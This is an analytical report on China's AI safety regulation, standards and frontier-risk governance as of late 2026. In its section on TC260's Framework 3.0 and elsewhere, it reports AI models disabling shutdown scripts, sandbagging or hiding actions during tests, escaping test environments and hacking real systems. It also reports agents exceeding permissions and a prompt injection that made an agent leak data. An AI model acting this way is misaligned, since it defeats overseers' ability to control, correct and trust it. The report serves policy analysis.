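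Accounts of who signed the revision differ. Concordia AI counted 22 signatories, the original 17 plus five more companies, including ZTE and Honor. DeepSeek was among the original 17, but AI Frontiers wrote that it was missing from the second round. The website may have kept the earlier signatories on its list whether or not they had endorsed the new text.

Three Chinese companies have also joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Zhipu signed there, and 01.AI and MiniMax followed in 2025. These commitments are more demanding than the Chinese ones because each company must publish a framework stating which risks would be intolerable. Such policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American group that evaluates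 models. By October 2025, none of the three Chinese companies had met the commitments, and compliance among the other signatories was uneven.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework two years after signing. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one either, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit, asked seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the overall grades and three of the six category grades.

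| Company | Based in | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | F | D |
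| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies do best on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are ahead of Meta and xAI. They do worst on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. It calls their reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" toward existential risk.

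The index rewards companies that publish, so a Chinese developer that tests its models privately, or only for a regulator, gets little credit. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also did not return the institute's questionnaire. The index can give too much credit for published promises, too. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached red lines.

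Several changes came too late for the index. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi models' ability to help with cyberattacks. The staged release could matter most if other Chinese developers copy it, use the early stages to look for dangerous capabilities, and publish the weights last.

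## What does Chinese law require of AI developers?

A company that offers an AI chatbot to the public in China must file it with the authorities, test it for banned content, label what it generates and keep monitoring it after launch. No binding rule specifically requires a developer to test whether a model could help design a biological weapon, hack networks on its own or escape human control. Most of the rules apply only to public services, so they don't cover models that a company uses internally or releases for download.

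### The rules in force in December 2026

The CAC and its partner ministries have regulated AI one type of product at a time, first recommendation feeds, then deepfakes, chatbots and artificial companions. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) describes the latest rules as a shift from general principles to detailed requirements for specific kinds of risk. The table gives the status of each instrument on 6 December 2026.

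| Instrument | Date | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | In force since 1 March 2022 | Yes |
| Rules on synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | In force since 10 January 2023 | Yes |
| Interim measures on generative AI services | In force since 15 August 2023 | Yes |
| Labelling measures for AI-generated content | In force since 1 September 2025 | Yes |
| National standard on generative AI safety | In force since 1 November 2025 | Formally recommended, but the CAC applies it to filings |
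| Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Part of a law, but creates no duties for them |
| Ethics review measures | In force since 2 April 2026 | Yes, on a trial basis |
| Opinions on AI agents | Issued 8 May 2026 | No, a policy document |
| Interim measures on human-like companions | In force since 15 July 2026 | Yes |

The recommendation rules cover news and video feeds, search rankings and online shops. Users must be able to switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonable prices, according to Han Kun. The synthetic media rules apply to companies that supply the technology and those that run the service. Both sets of rules require filings from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", meaning services that could shape what people think or get them to act together.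 This test concerns political influence, so even a service with a weak model can meet it.

The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law has high legal rank but little content. It commits the state to support AI research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. *AI Safety in China* notes that the clause is in the chapter on support and promotion and adds no obligations for developers. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* suggests that the clause could lead to further rules.

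The ethics measures affect a developer's own work much more, because they require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a further expert review. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes these projects as activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. The guide dates the measures to 20 March, probably the day the ministries signed them, since Han Kun says they were published and took effect on 2 April.

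### Companions and agents

The companion measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and tutoring tools are exempt. The measures took effect on 15 July (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

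China's rules on AI companion services ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and require a guardian's consent before children under 14 use other companion services. Providers may not foster emotional dependence, and they must contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life appears to be in danger. The December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would also have required a human to take over the conversation in such cases. The final text replaces this with "necessary intervention measures", according to AI Safety in China, which expected the CAC to drop demands that companies would struggle to meet at scale.

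China has so far issued only guidance on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes "implementation guidelines" from May. These ask developers to distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may make alone. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to introduce filing, testing and product recalls. For offices and entertainment, the guidelines rely mainly on self-assessment and industry rules. On 1 July, the standards committee TC260 added security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).

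The May document gives loss of operational control low priority, listing it alongside data poisoning and privacy leaks. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) attributes this to a common view among Chinese experts that stories of runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they think, people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access or shut it down.

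These are sensible precautions, but no binding rule written for agents yet requires companies to take them. Limits on permissions can also fail. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July went beyond the access anyone had given them.

### How a company launches a chatbot

A Shanghai start-up that wants to offer the public a chatbot based on its own language model must carry out a security assessment and file the service, because the authorities will treat the chatbot as able to influence public opinion. The start-up applies through the CAC's Shanghai office, and the national CAC makes the final decision. If it builds the chatbot on another developer's filed model instead, it usually needs only a simpler local registration.

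The national standard sets out what the security assessment should cover. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of the final version, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 types of risk in five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", from subversion and separatism to terrorism, pornography and false information.
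- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or health.
- Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement and the disclosure of trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including their privacy, reputation and health.
- Two concern inaccurate or useless answers in services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

Long before it files, the company must sample every source of training data. It can't collect from a source if more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting the data, it must sample each source again and filter everything. An assessor then checks at least 4,000 items by hand for each medium, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must be clean. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 per cent must pass. The company also needs consent to train on personal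 information and a named person in charge of intellectual property.

Next, the company tests the model's answers with a set of at least 2,000 questions, which it must write and update every month. The set must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the groups on core values and discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks. The assessor draws 1,000 questions for human review and another 1,000 for automated review. In each review, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

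A model can therefore give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The pass mark applies to all the risks together, so good results on discrimination can make up for poor ones on privacy. In practice, the CAC may be much stricter about political answers than the pass mark implies. The test also applies to the model's own output before any outside filtering, so the company cannot pass simply by adding a filter to a model that hasn't been trained to avoid bad answers.

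A separate test covers refusals. The company prepares at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, and the assessor draws at least 300 from each set. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused all political questions would fail this test, so the company must train it to discuss politics acceptably.

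The company can do this testing itself or hire an outside organization, and it submits the results with its filing. CSET's translators question how enforceable the stricter parts of the standard are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

Before launch, the company also has to set up labelling. The September 2025 measures require visible or audible labels on much AI-generated content, and a hidden label in the file's data that identifies it as AI-generated and names the provider. Platforms distributing the content have to check for these labels and warn their users.

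Once the chatbot is running, the company needs staff to monitor it, a way for users to complain and a rule for suspending people who repeatedly enter illegal content. It must assess safety again after an important update. If the company later adds a virtual friend, it must do another assessment, covering subjects such as users in distress and the protection of minors, and send the report to the Shanghai office before launching the feature. It must assess the service again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores have to check that the company has done these assessments.

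Under the generative AI measures, the CAC can inspect a service after launch, require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend the service. For AI companions, the provincial office reviews the assessment reports every year and can order a new assessment or visit the company. Officials can also summon the company's legal representative or principal officer if a serious risk appears.

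### What the tests look for

The next table sorts the start-up's steps by the kind of danger they could reveal.

| Step | Political content | Ordinary harm | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data checks | Yes | Yes: discrimination, privacy, copyright | No |
| Test of 1,000 answers | Yes | Yes: all five groups of risks | No |
| Questions to refuse | Yes | Yes: discrimination, violence | No |
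| Questions to answer | Yes | Yes: needless refusals on health, age and gender | No |
| Checks of code and hidden backdoors | No | Yes: tampering and data theft | No |
| Labelling | No | Yes: deception | No |
| Companion assessment | Indirectly, through training data | Yes: dependence, self-harm, children | No |

The "core values" group mixes political risks such as subversion with ordinary harms such as violence and pornography. Most of the 31 risks would be familiar to regulators elsewhere, but the political ones get disproportionate attention. The company needs at least 200 banned keywords for each risk in the core values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no minimum for the other groups.

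None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability. The company could add a question about making nerve gas to the terrorism category, and a model that explained how would fail it. But a refusal does not show what the model could do if somebody got past its safeguards. According to Concordia AI, CAICT found that Chinese evaluations generally focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks.

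TC260's Framework 3.0 does address the gravest dangers, but it is not binding.

### Internal use, research and downloadable weights

The generative AI measures exempt companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it internally for months without filing anything. Latham & Watkins thinks the companion measures probably exempt internal and research use too, because they apply to services for the public.

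This gap matters because an AI agent that breaks out of its developer's computers can do damage even if it has never had a customer, so the danger isn't limited to what chatbots tell the public. General laws on cybersecurity, data and crime still apply, and an ethics committee should have reviewed the project. How much the committee would help depends on supporting standards. In the spring, CAICT and another institute announced plans to write these standards, which would cover risk assessment and the skills reviewers need.

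Chinese regulation also exempts the release of open models, according to a 2025 article in *Science* cited by AI Safety in China. The lead drafters of two expert AI laws wrote the article with colleagues from industry. A company that runs a chatbot on its open-weight model still has to file the chatbot, so the model goes through the content tests. The filing does not protect anyone who encounters a copy with its safeguards removed. If whoever altered the copy works outside China and serves no users there, the filing rules do not apply to them.

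Regulators treat a service differently from released weights. Under the standard's section on models that run on a phone or other device, users must activate the service through an official channel, and the provider must check the model's output, keep safety logs and send out security updates. A developer cannot impose these requirements on copies of its weights that other people hold.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, argue that open models do not urgently need regulation yet but could soon, for instance after a jump in capability. They find that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of these models or track how they spread. According to Concordia AI, they propose a permanent assessment centre and three levels of risk, the highest covering very capable models that could pose serious threats if misused. Liao and Zhang are right to include capability,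 which is not part of the current filing test, but the centre would need to assess models before their release.

### How much enforcement is there?

The CAC's published figures mostly concern content and misuse. In June 2025 it said that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content. By the end of 2024, it had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services. Shanghai's regulator ran a special campaign on generative AI in late 2025, but Bird & Bird's *China TMT* gives no case numbers for it.

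So the regulator acts on a large scale, but the figures do not include the number of developers that failed a security assessment. Outsiders would need that number to judge how strict the filing system is.

Fines are not much of a threat to a large company. Under the companion measures, a provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum is 200,000 yuan, for violations that endanger people's lives or health and cause harm. The CAC's power to suspend services is the stronger deterrent, because a suspension would cost a popular service far more than a fine.

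### Why there is no comprehensive AI law

The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and groups of scholars began publishing their own drafts. The national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, who led one of the expert drafts, denies that the project has stalled. In essays covered by AI Safety in China, she argues that the legislature is moving towards changes across the whole legal system, such as adding AI clauses to the Road Traffic Safety Law. In April 2026, two articles in state media warned that a unified law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, and one said that the conditions for it were "not ripe".

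Ministries can issue and revise their own rules much faster than the legislature can pass a law, which helps explain why officials are in no hurry to seek one. The companion measures went from draft to final text in about four months. The drawback is that each rule covers the product its drafters were worried about, and nobody has been responsible for writing a rule on the capabilities of the underlying model.

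### What the expert drafts propose for frontier models

The most developed proposal is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law. It would create a dedicated AI regulator, require licences for high-risk activities and impose special duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. In spring 2026 its drafters outlined a fourth version that addresses "extreme safety risks". Developers would have to monitor and assess models throughout their life and take technical measures against catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. These duties would also extend to AI agents.

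Zhang's group published its draft AI law in March 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) notes that the draft pays special attention to "critical AI". According to the translators of Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the draft also sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and would let developers train on copyrighted works in most cases. In 2026, scholars at Zhang's university called for the law to cover frontier safety standards, early warning, emergency response and accountability for extreme risks.

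A third group, at Nanjing University, released a 13-page draft "basic law" in April 2026 that leaves the details to later regulations. It would ban some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and class others as high-risk, mostly based on where people use AI and whom it affects. Systems that could cause "systemic risk" through automated decisions or mass dissemination would also count as high-risk. These could include some frontier models, but the draft does not base its duties on capabilities such as hacking or designing pathogens.

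Only the Academy's outline comes close to requiring developers to look for catastrophic risks, and its published summary does not define the threshold at which a developer would have to stop. Still, the drafts show that the idea has respectable support in China. The *Science* article urged "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and asked developers to be more open about their safety measures. Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek were among its co-authors, though neither company had published a frontier safety framework by June 2026.

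### Who pays when AI causes harm?

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, in 24 articles. The lawyer Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that this judicial policy document creates no new law but carries considerable weight with lower courts. The guidance's main rule is that a person harmed by AI must normally prove the defendant was at fault. Stricter liability applies only where an existing law provides for it. The court wanted to avoid discouraging innovation while the industry is young.

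The Hangzhou Internet Court had already taken a fault-based approach in January 2026, when it dismissed a user's claim against a chatbot's developer, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. In 2025 the chatbot had given the user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted that it was right and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong.

Under guidance from China's Supreme People's Court, AI itself cannot be responsible, so liability falls on the people and companies that develop, provide or use it. A provider that learns its service is generating content that violates someone's rights, such as a defamatory deepfake, may be liable if it does not act promptly. Courts can also issue injunctions when waiting would cause serious and irreversible harm, according to CADE's *China’s Supreme People’s Court issues AI-generated content guidelines*. MLex's *China top court issues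 first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026) reports that the court left open whether training on copyrighted works is infringement and whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted.

The guidance could matter for frontier AI even though the court wrote it mainly for everyday disputes. If criminals used an open-weight model to attack a hospital and the hospital sued the developer, judges following the guidance would assess fault by considering the system's autonomy, its potential risks, the precautions taken and whether the developer could foresee and control the danger. The hospital could argue that a careful developer would have tested the model's hacking capabilities before releasing it. The developer could reply that no binding rule required such a test and that it could not control how others used the weights.

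The hospital would also struggle to get evidence, since the developer holds the training and testing records. In copyright cases, the guidance lets courts require a developer that denies infringement to produce such records. Zhao does not mention a similar provision for cases about dangerous models.

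## How do China's safety standards treat the gravest AI risks?

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, describes the gravest AI risks in some detail, but companies don't have to follow it. It warns of models that deceive their testers, refuse to shut down and break into real computer systems. The tests that a chatbot must pass before launch still don't check for any of these behaviors.

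TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. It drafted the text under the CAC's guidance, with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a CAC technical centre, research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). So the regulator that would probably enforce any future rule helped choose which risks the framework covers.

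### The principles and the three classes of risk

The framework begins with five principles:

1. Regulators should tolerate experiments, for instance in "sandboxes" where companies try out new products under supervision. They should still act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.
2. They should grade risks and match the response to the grade.
3. Technical measures and good management should work together, and developers, service providers and users should each have their own responsibilities.
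4. Countries should coordinate their rules and standards, through WAICO among other bodies.
5. People should be able to trust AI applications, and AI should always remain under human control.

When it introduces these principles, TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and preventing risks the starting point and the goal. It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which implies that China does not think such norms exist yet.

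TC260 then sorts the risks by where they come from.

| Class | Source of the risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing systems | False answers, bias, poisoned training data, stolen model weights, models that hide their abilities |
| From application | Accidents and misuse when people put AI to work | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks |
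| Derivative | AI's wider effects on society | Disruption of social structures, the environment, culture and ethics; AI that escapes human control |

TC260's framework lists as an inherent risk of AI the use of export controls by some countries to cut others off from chips, software and services, though this has little to do with how AI works. It doesn't name the United States, but most Chinese readers would understand which country is meant. An American official would call this a trade dispute, but the framework puts it in the same class as a model that deceives its evaluators. Both are matters of *anquan*, which the headings of the English version consistently translate as "safety".

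The middle chapters set out technical measures for each class of risk, then a chapter on governance, which covers sandboxes, company management and the state's own capacity, and then guidelines for those who develop, deploy, operate and use models. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) summarises the division of labour. Government departments improve the rules, standards and monitoring, while companies build safety into every step from a product's design to its retirement and prepare to find, locate and deal with problems.

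### Grading

Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading risks by where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. An agent that helps run a power grid should therefore face stricter measures than an app that suggests recipes, even if both use the same model.

This is a reasonable way to grade products, but it works less well for the most capable models in development. A model used only by its developer's own engineers has almost no scale and no public setting, so it would rate low on two of the three tests, whatever it could do. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why a low grade could be a mistake, since the agents responsible were not a product anyone had bought. The grade would depend largely on how heavily the grader weighs intelligence against the other two tests.

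### Agents

TC260 gives agents more space than any other subject in the appendices. Appendix 2, a risk management framework for agents, is nine pages long in Chinese, compared with three pages for grading and two for the general principles of trustworthy AI.

In the main text TC260 divides agent risks into four kinds. Suppose that a company uses an agent to pay its invoices:

- A thief could steal the agent's credentials, or the company could give it access to accounts it doesn't need.
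- The agent could misunderstand its instructions, or an attacker could redirect it towards another goal.
- A plug-in that the agent relies on could feed it false data.
- Someone could plant false bank details in its long-term memory, where they would affect payments for months.

Three of these are familiar security problems, and an engineer could limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do. The risk in the agent's own reasoning is closest to what frontier researchers worry about, because the agent itself can be at fault.

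The interest in agents grew out of experience with OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February, and in March the national cybersecurity emergency team described how hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, according to Concordia AI. TC260 soon drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing the software.

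China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) carries an interview with Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Wen sees a structural shift from the internet age, when people projected real life into cyberspace, to the present, when agents act in cyberspace with effects on the real world. This shift also explains why version 3.0 has a separate section on robots. Among other things, TC260 fears that one malfunctioning machine in a warehouse or vehicle fleet could set off a chain of accidents.

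### Loss of control, from definition to response

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found that Chinese writers had no settled definition of AI "loss of control" (失控). The glossary distinguishes between a machine that stops working according to its rules or people's wishes and one that people can no longer steer and manage. A delivery robot that drives into a wall is out of control only in the first sense, because people can still pick it up and switch it off.

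Framework 3.0 uses the idea in both senses, and the danger turns up in all three classes of risk.

It appears first among the inherent risks, described as behaviour that departs from what the developer expected. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources nobody gave it, bypass safeguards, deceive evaluators or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 includes a box of examples, which it attributes to industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. Still others broke out of their test environment to improve their scores and hacked real systems outside it. TC260 names no models, but the last case resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face two months earlier.

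Among the risks from application, TC260 describes an agent with a legitimate goal that decides by itself to attack a computer system. TC260 says that in serious cases this could cause large cyber incidents without warning. The third and most general mention comes under derivative risks, where TC260 says AI may escape human control altogether.

The fifth principle calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much the same list as the Politburo's study session produced in 2025. CNR quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, who describes tests that change with the technology and continue throughout a system's life. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

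TC260 acknowledges that some models behave differently when they notice they are being tested, and that this threatens the validity of safety evaluations. A company could therefore assess its model honestly, a third party could confirm the result, and both could be wrong. More testing will not solve this problem, and detecting such deception would also require other methods, such as monitoring a model after release or examining its internal workings.

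Testing has gaps even in areas that are easier to check than deception. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told reporters that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

TC260 also devotes the least space to technical measures against derivative risks, only one of which is escape from human control. In the Chinese text, these measures take up about one page, compared with about two for inherent risks and about three for risks from application.

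### What changed between 2024 and 2026

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the first of its kind in China, in September 2024. AI Safety in China noted its "substantial treatment" of frontier risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the 2025 version keeps the same structure but divides risks into finer classes and adds principles for grading them. Version 3.0 also classifies risks first, then covers technical countermeasures and governance.

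The dangers themselves have come to look more immediate.

| Risk | Versions 1.0 and 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future; from 2025, a principle on preventing it | A future danger with early signs in existing models; the principle now names agents |
| Self-improving AI | A sudden leap in intelligence that might come (2025) | A trend that AI already shows |
| Cyberattack | Mainly a crime that AI makes easier | Also something an agent may begin on its own |
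| Biological and chemical weapons | Help for people without expertise | Absent from the preface's account of new dangers |
| Open weights | Criminals could train "malicious models" (2025) | Users can strip out safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |

In version 1.0, the drafters already said they could not rule out AI that obtained resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0, they added the sudden leap in intelligence and the principle of preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance (China Daily, 2025). Wang said the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

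In the 2026 preface, TC260 goes further on self-improvement, stating that AI is already showing signs of recursively improving itself and so speeding up its own progress. It says that whether the pace and direction of this progress will exceed what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance". This is a notable change for an official Chinese document, because it presents self-improvement as an observation rather than a scenario. The preface offers no specific remedy, such as a limit on how far a developer may let AI systems do AI research.

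Version 3.0 expanded its coverage of cyberattacks the most, with a separate section on the spread of attack skills to untrained people, defences that cannot keep up, and attacks that AI agents carry out on their own. China's security establishment had its own reasons for this emphasis. The day before the release, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. But Chinese models pose risks too. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a British government test environment.

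Coverage of biological and chemical weapons has been more consistent. Version 1.0 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain them, and version 2.0 also covered the subject. The preface to version 3.0 presents cyberattacks, physical harm and self-improvement as the new concerns and does not mention these weapons. But AI Safety in China reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged AI-related biological risks alongside loss of control. Other parts of the government have taken a narrower view. China's white paper on arms control covers AI and dual-use chemicals but, as Concordia AI pointed out, no other AI-assisted route to such weapons.

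The most revealing change is in the treatment of open weights, because it concerns the business of China's leading developers. In version 2.0, TC260 admitted that open models could help criminals, but it proposed only better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this remedy "unsatisfying" but welcomed the admission. Version 3.0 is more exact. It states that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that the developer cannot update all the copies.

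TC260 lists this alongside complaints that the makers of closed models alone decide on the safeguards, which outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. Both criticisms are fair, but deleting a safeguard has worse consequences than keeping it opaque, since an opaque safeguard may still stop a terrorist.

Version 3.0 also prohibits certain ways of downloading and using open-source models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a fuller Chinese text of the conversation with Wen. These rules apply to whoever obtains the model. They could guide a Chinese company that wants to use open models responsibly, but a criminal has no reason to follow a voluntary guide.

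### What a developer could still do

If a Chinese developer found during training that its new model could break into well-defended networks without help, the framework would encourage the company to assess the danger and strengthen its safeguards. But the framework creates no legal duties, so the company could also finish training, tell nobody and publish the weights without breaching it.

Four things that would constrain the company are missing or weak:

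- **A threshold.** The grading principle names three factors but no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to train or release.
- **A duty to stop.** TC260 can recommend that a company pause, but it cannot order one to.
- **A compulsory outside audit.** The Straits Times found that Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments, and envisage outside bodies testing open models. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates.
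- **A penalty.** A company that disregards the framework faces no fine for doing so.

TC260 can write numerical limits, as its chatbot standard shows. Limits for hacking or biology are harder to set because researchers disagree about which test results show a real danger. But researchers have started to set them, and TC260 could have borrowed Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines for its grading principles.

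Wen responds to such criticism by arguing that a voluntary document can still constrain companies. Regulators can use it as a "ruler" when they supervise AI products, and companies that follow it may win more trust from users. The first point is more persuasive, because an official who summons a company after an accident will want a standard for what it should have done, and the framework is the obvious choice. Lawyers might use it in the same way, since the Supreme People's Court has told judges to consider what precautions a developer took. But both uses come after the harm, when it may be too late to contain a model whose weights are already public.

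### How guidance becomes an obligation

To turn a framework's broad recommendations into duties, TC260 first lists the standards to be written. It did this in January 2025 with its AI Safety Standards System, a blueprint for carrying out version 1.0 of the framework. Experts from companies, institutes and government bodies then draft each standard, and the national authorities publish it.

Standards can also start within industry. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told CNR that industry bodies could bring users and security companies together to write group standards, which may later become industry or national standards. When speed matters more than formal status, TC260 issues a practice guide, as it did on AI emergency response in September 2025.

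Once a standard is written, the state decides whether companies must follow it. The authorities can make it mandatory, as they did with labelling, or the CAC can apply a recommended standard to filings, as it does with chatbots.

The second route works only where a company needs the CAC's approval, and developers do not need approval to train a model, use it internally or publish its weights. Even a good recommended standard on dangerous capabilities could therefore bind no one for years unless a ministry also created a new requirement, such as a filing before the release of weights for models above a certain level of capability.

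Agents are the most likely exception. In their May 2026 guidelines, regulators already foresee filing, testing and recalls for agents in sensitive sectors. They also ask developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. If ministries introduce those filings, they will need tests, which a TC260 standard on agents could supply.

### The working group under Zhou Bowen

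TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety, on 20 March 2026. A special group on emerging technologies had previously handled AI safety along with other subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates IT security.

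At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Four days later TC260 published its priorities for the year, which Concordia AI considers the group's most immediate drafting work. The assessments in the right-hand column below are based on each priority's subject, because the published titles give little detail about the tests in the standards.

| Priority for 2026 | Likely bearing on frontier risks |
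|---|---|
| Classifying and grading AI applications | Indirect: could decide which systems face strict requirements |
| Assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities | Indirect: concerns how well organisations manage risk |
| Human-like interactive services | Little: mainly dependence and the protection of minors |
| Agent safety | Direct: unauthorised actions and loss of control |
| AI safety guardrails | Partial: could block dangerous requests, but not on copies without guardrails |
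| Data security and personal information | Little, apart from poisoned data |

Only one of the six clearly concerns a frontier risk. None is a standard for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, carry out a major cyberattack or deceive its evaluators. TC260 chose the list five months before it released version 3.0, so the new warnings about self-improvement and deception could still lead to additions. Work on agents is further along and includes a national standard on agent security and an industry standard for the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to other software.

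The group's leaders could build on existing frontier tests. Zhou's laboratory has run such tests on Chinese and foreign models. CAICT, where the group's vice-chair Wei Kai works, added frontier safety to its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026, with categories for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI called the update the benchmark's most comprehensive overhaul yet.

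CAICT's published tests cover less than its benchmark does. In 2025 it published results only on false answers and the security of coding models, and for the first half of 2026 it announced tests on only part of the new list. The first results covered agents that run on personal devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT usually does not name the products it tests, so the public cannot tell which companies need to improve.

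### Will the frontier provisions become binding?

Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that guidance in China often becomes binding quickly, as Sheehan and Singer expect and as happened with labelling. TC260 also repeats and sharpens its warnings each year, which gives companies notice of what regulators may demand later. It can update its framework every September, while a law would take far longer to amend.

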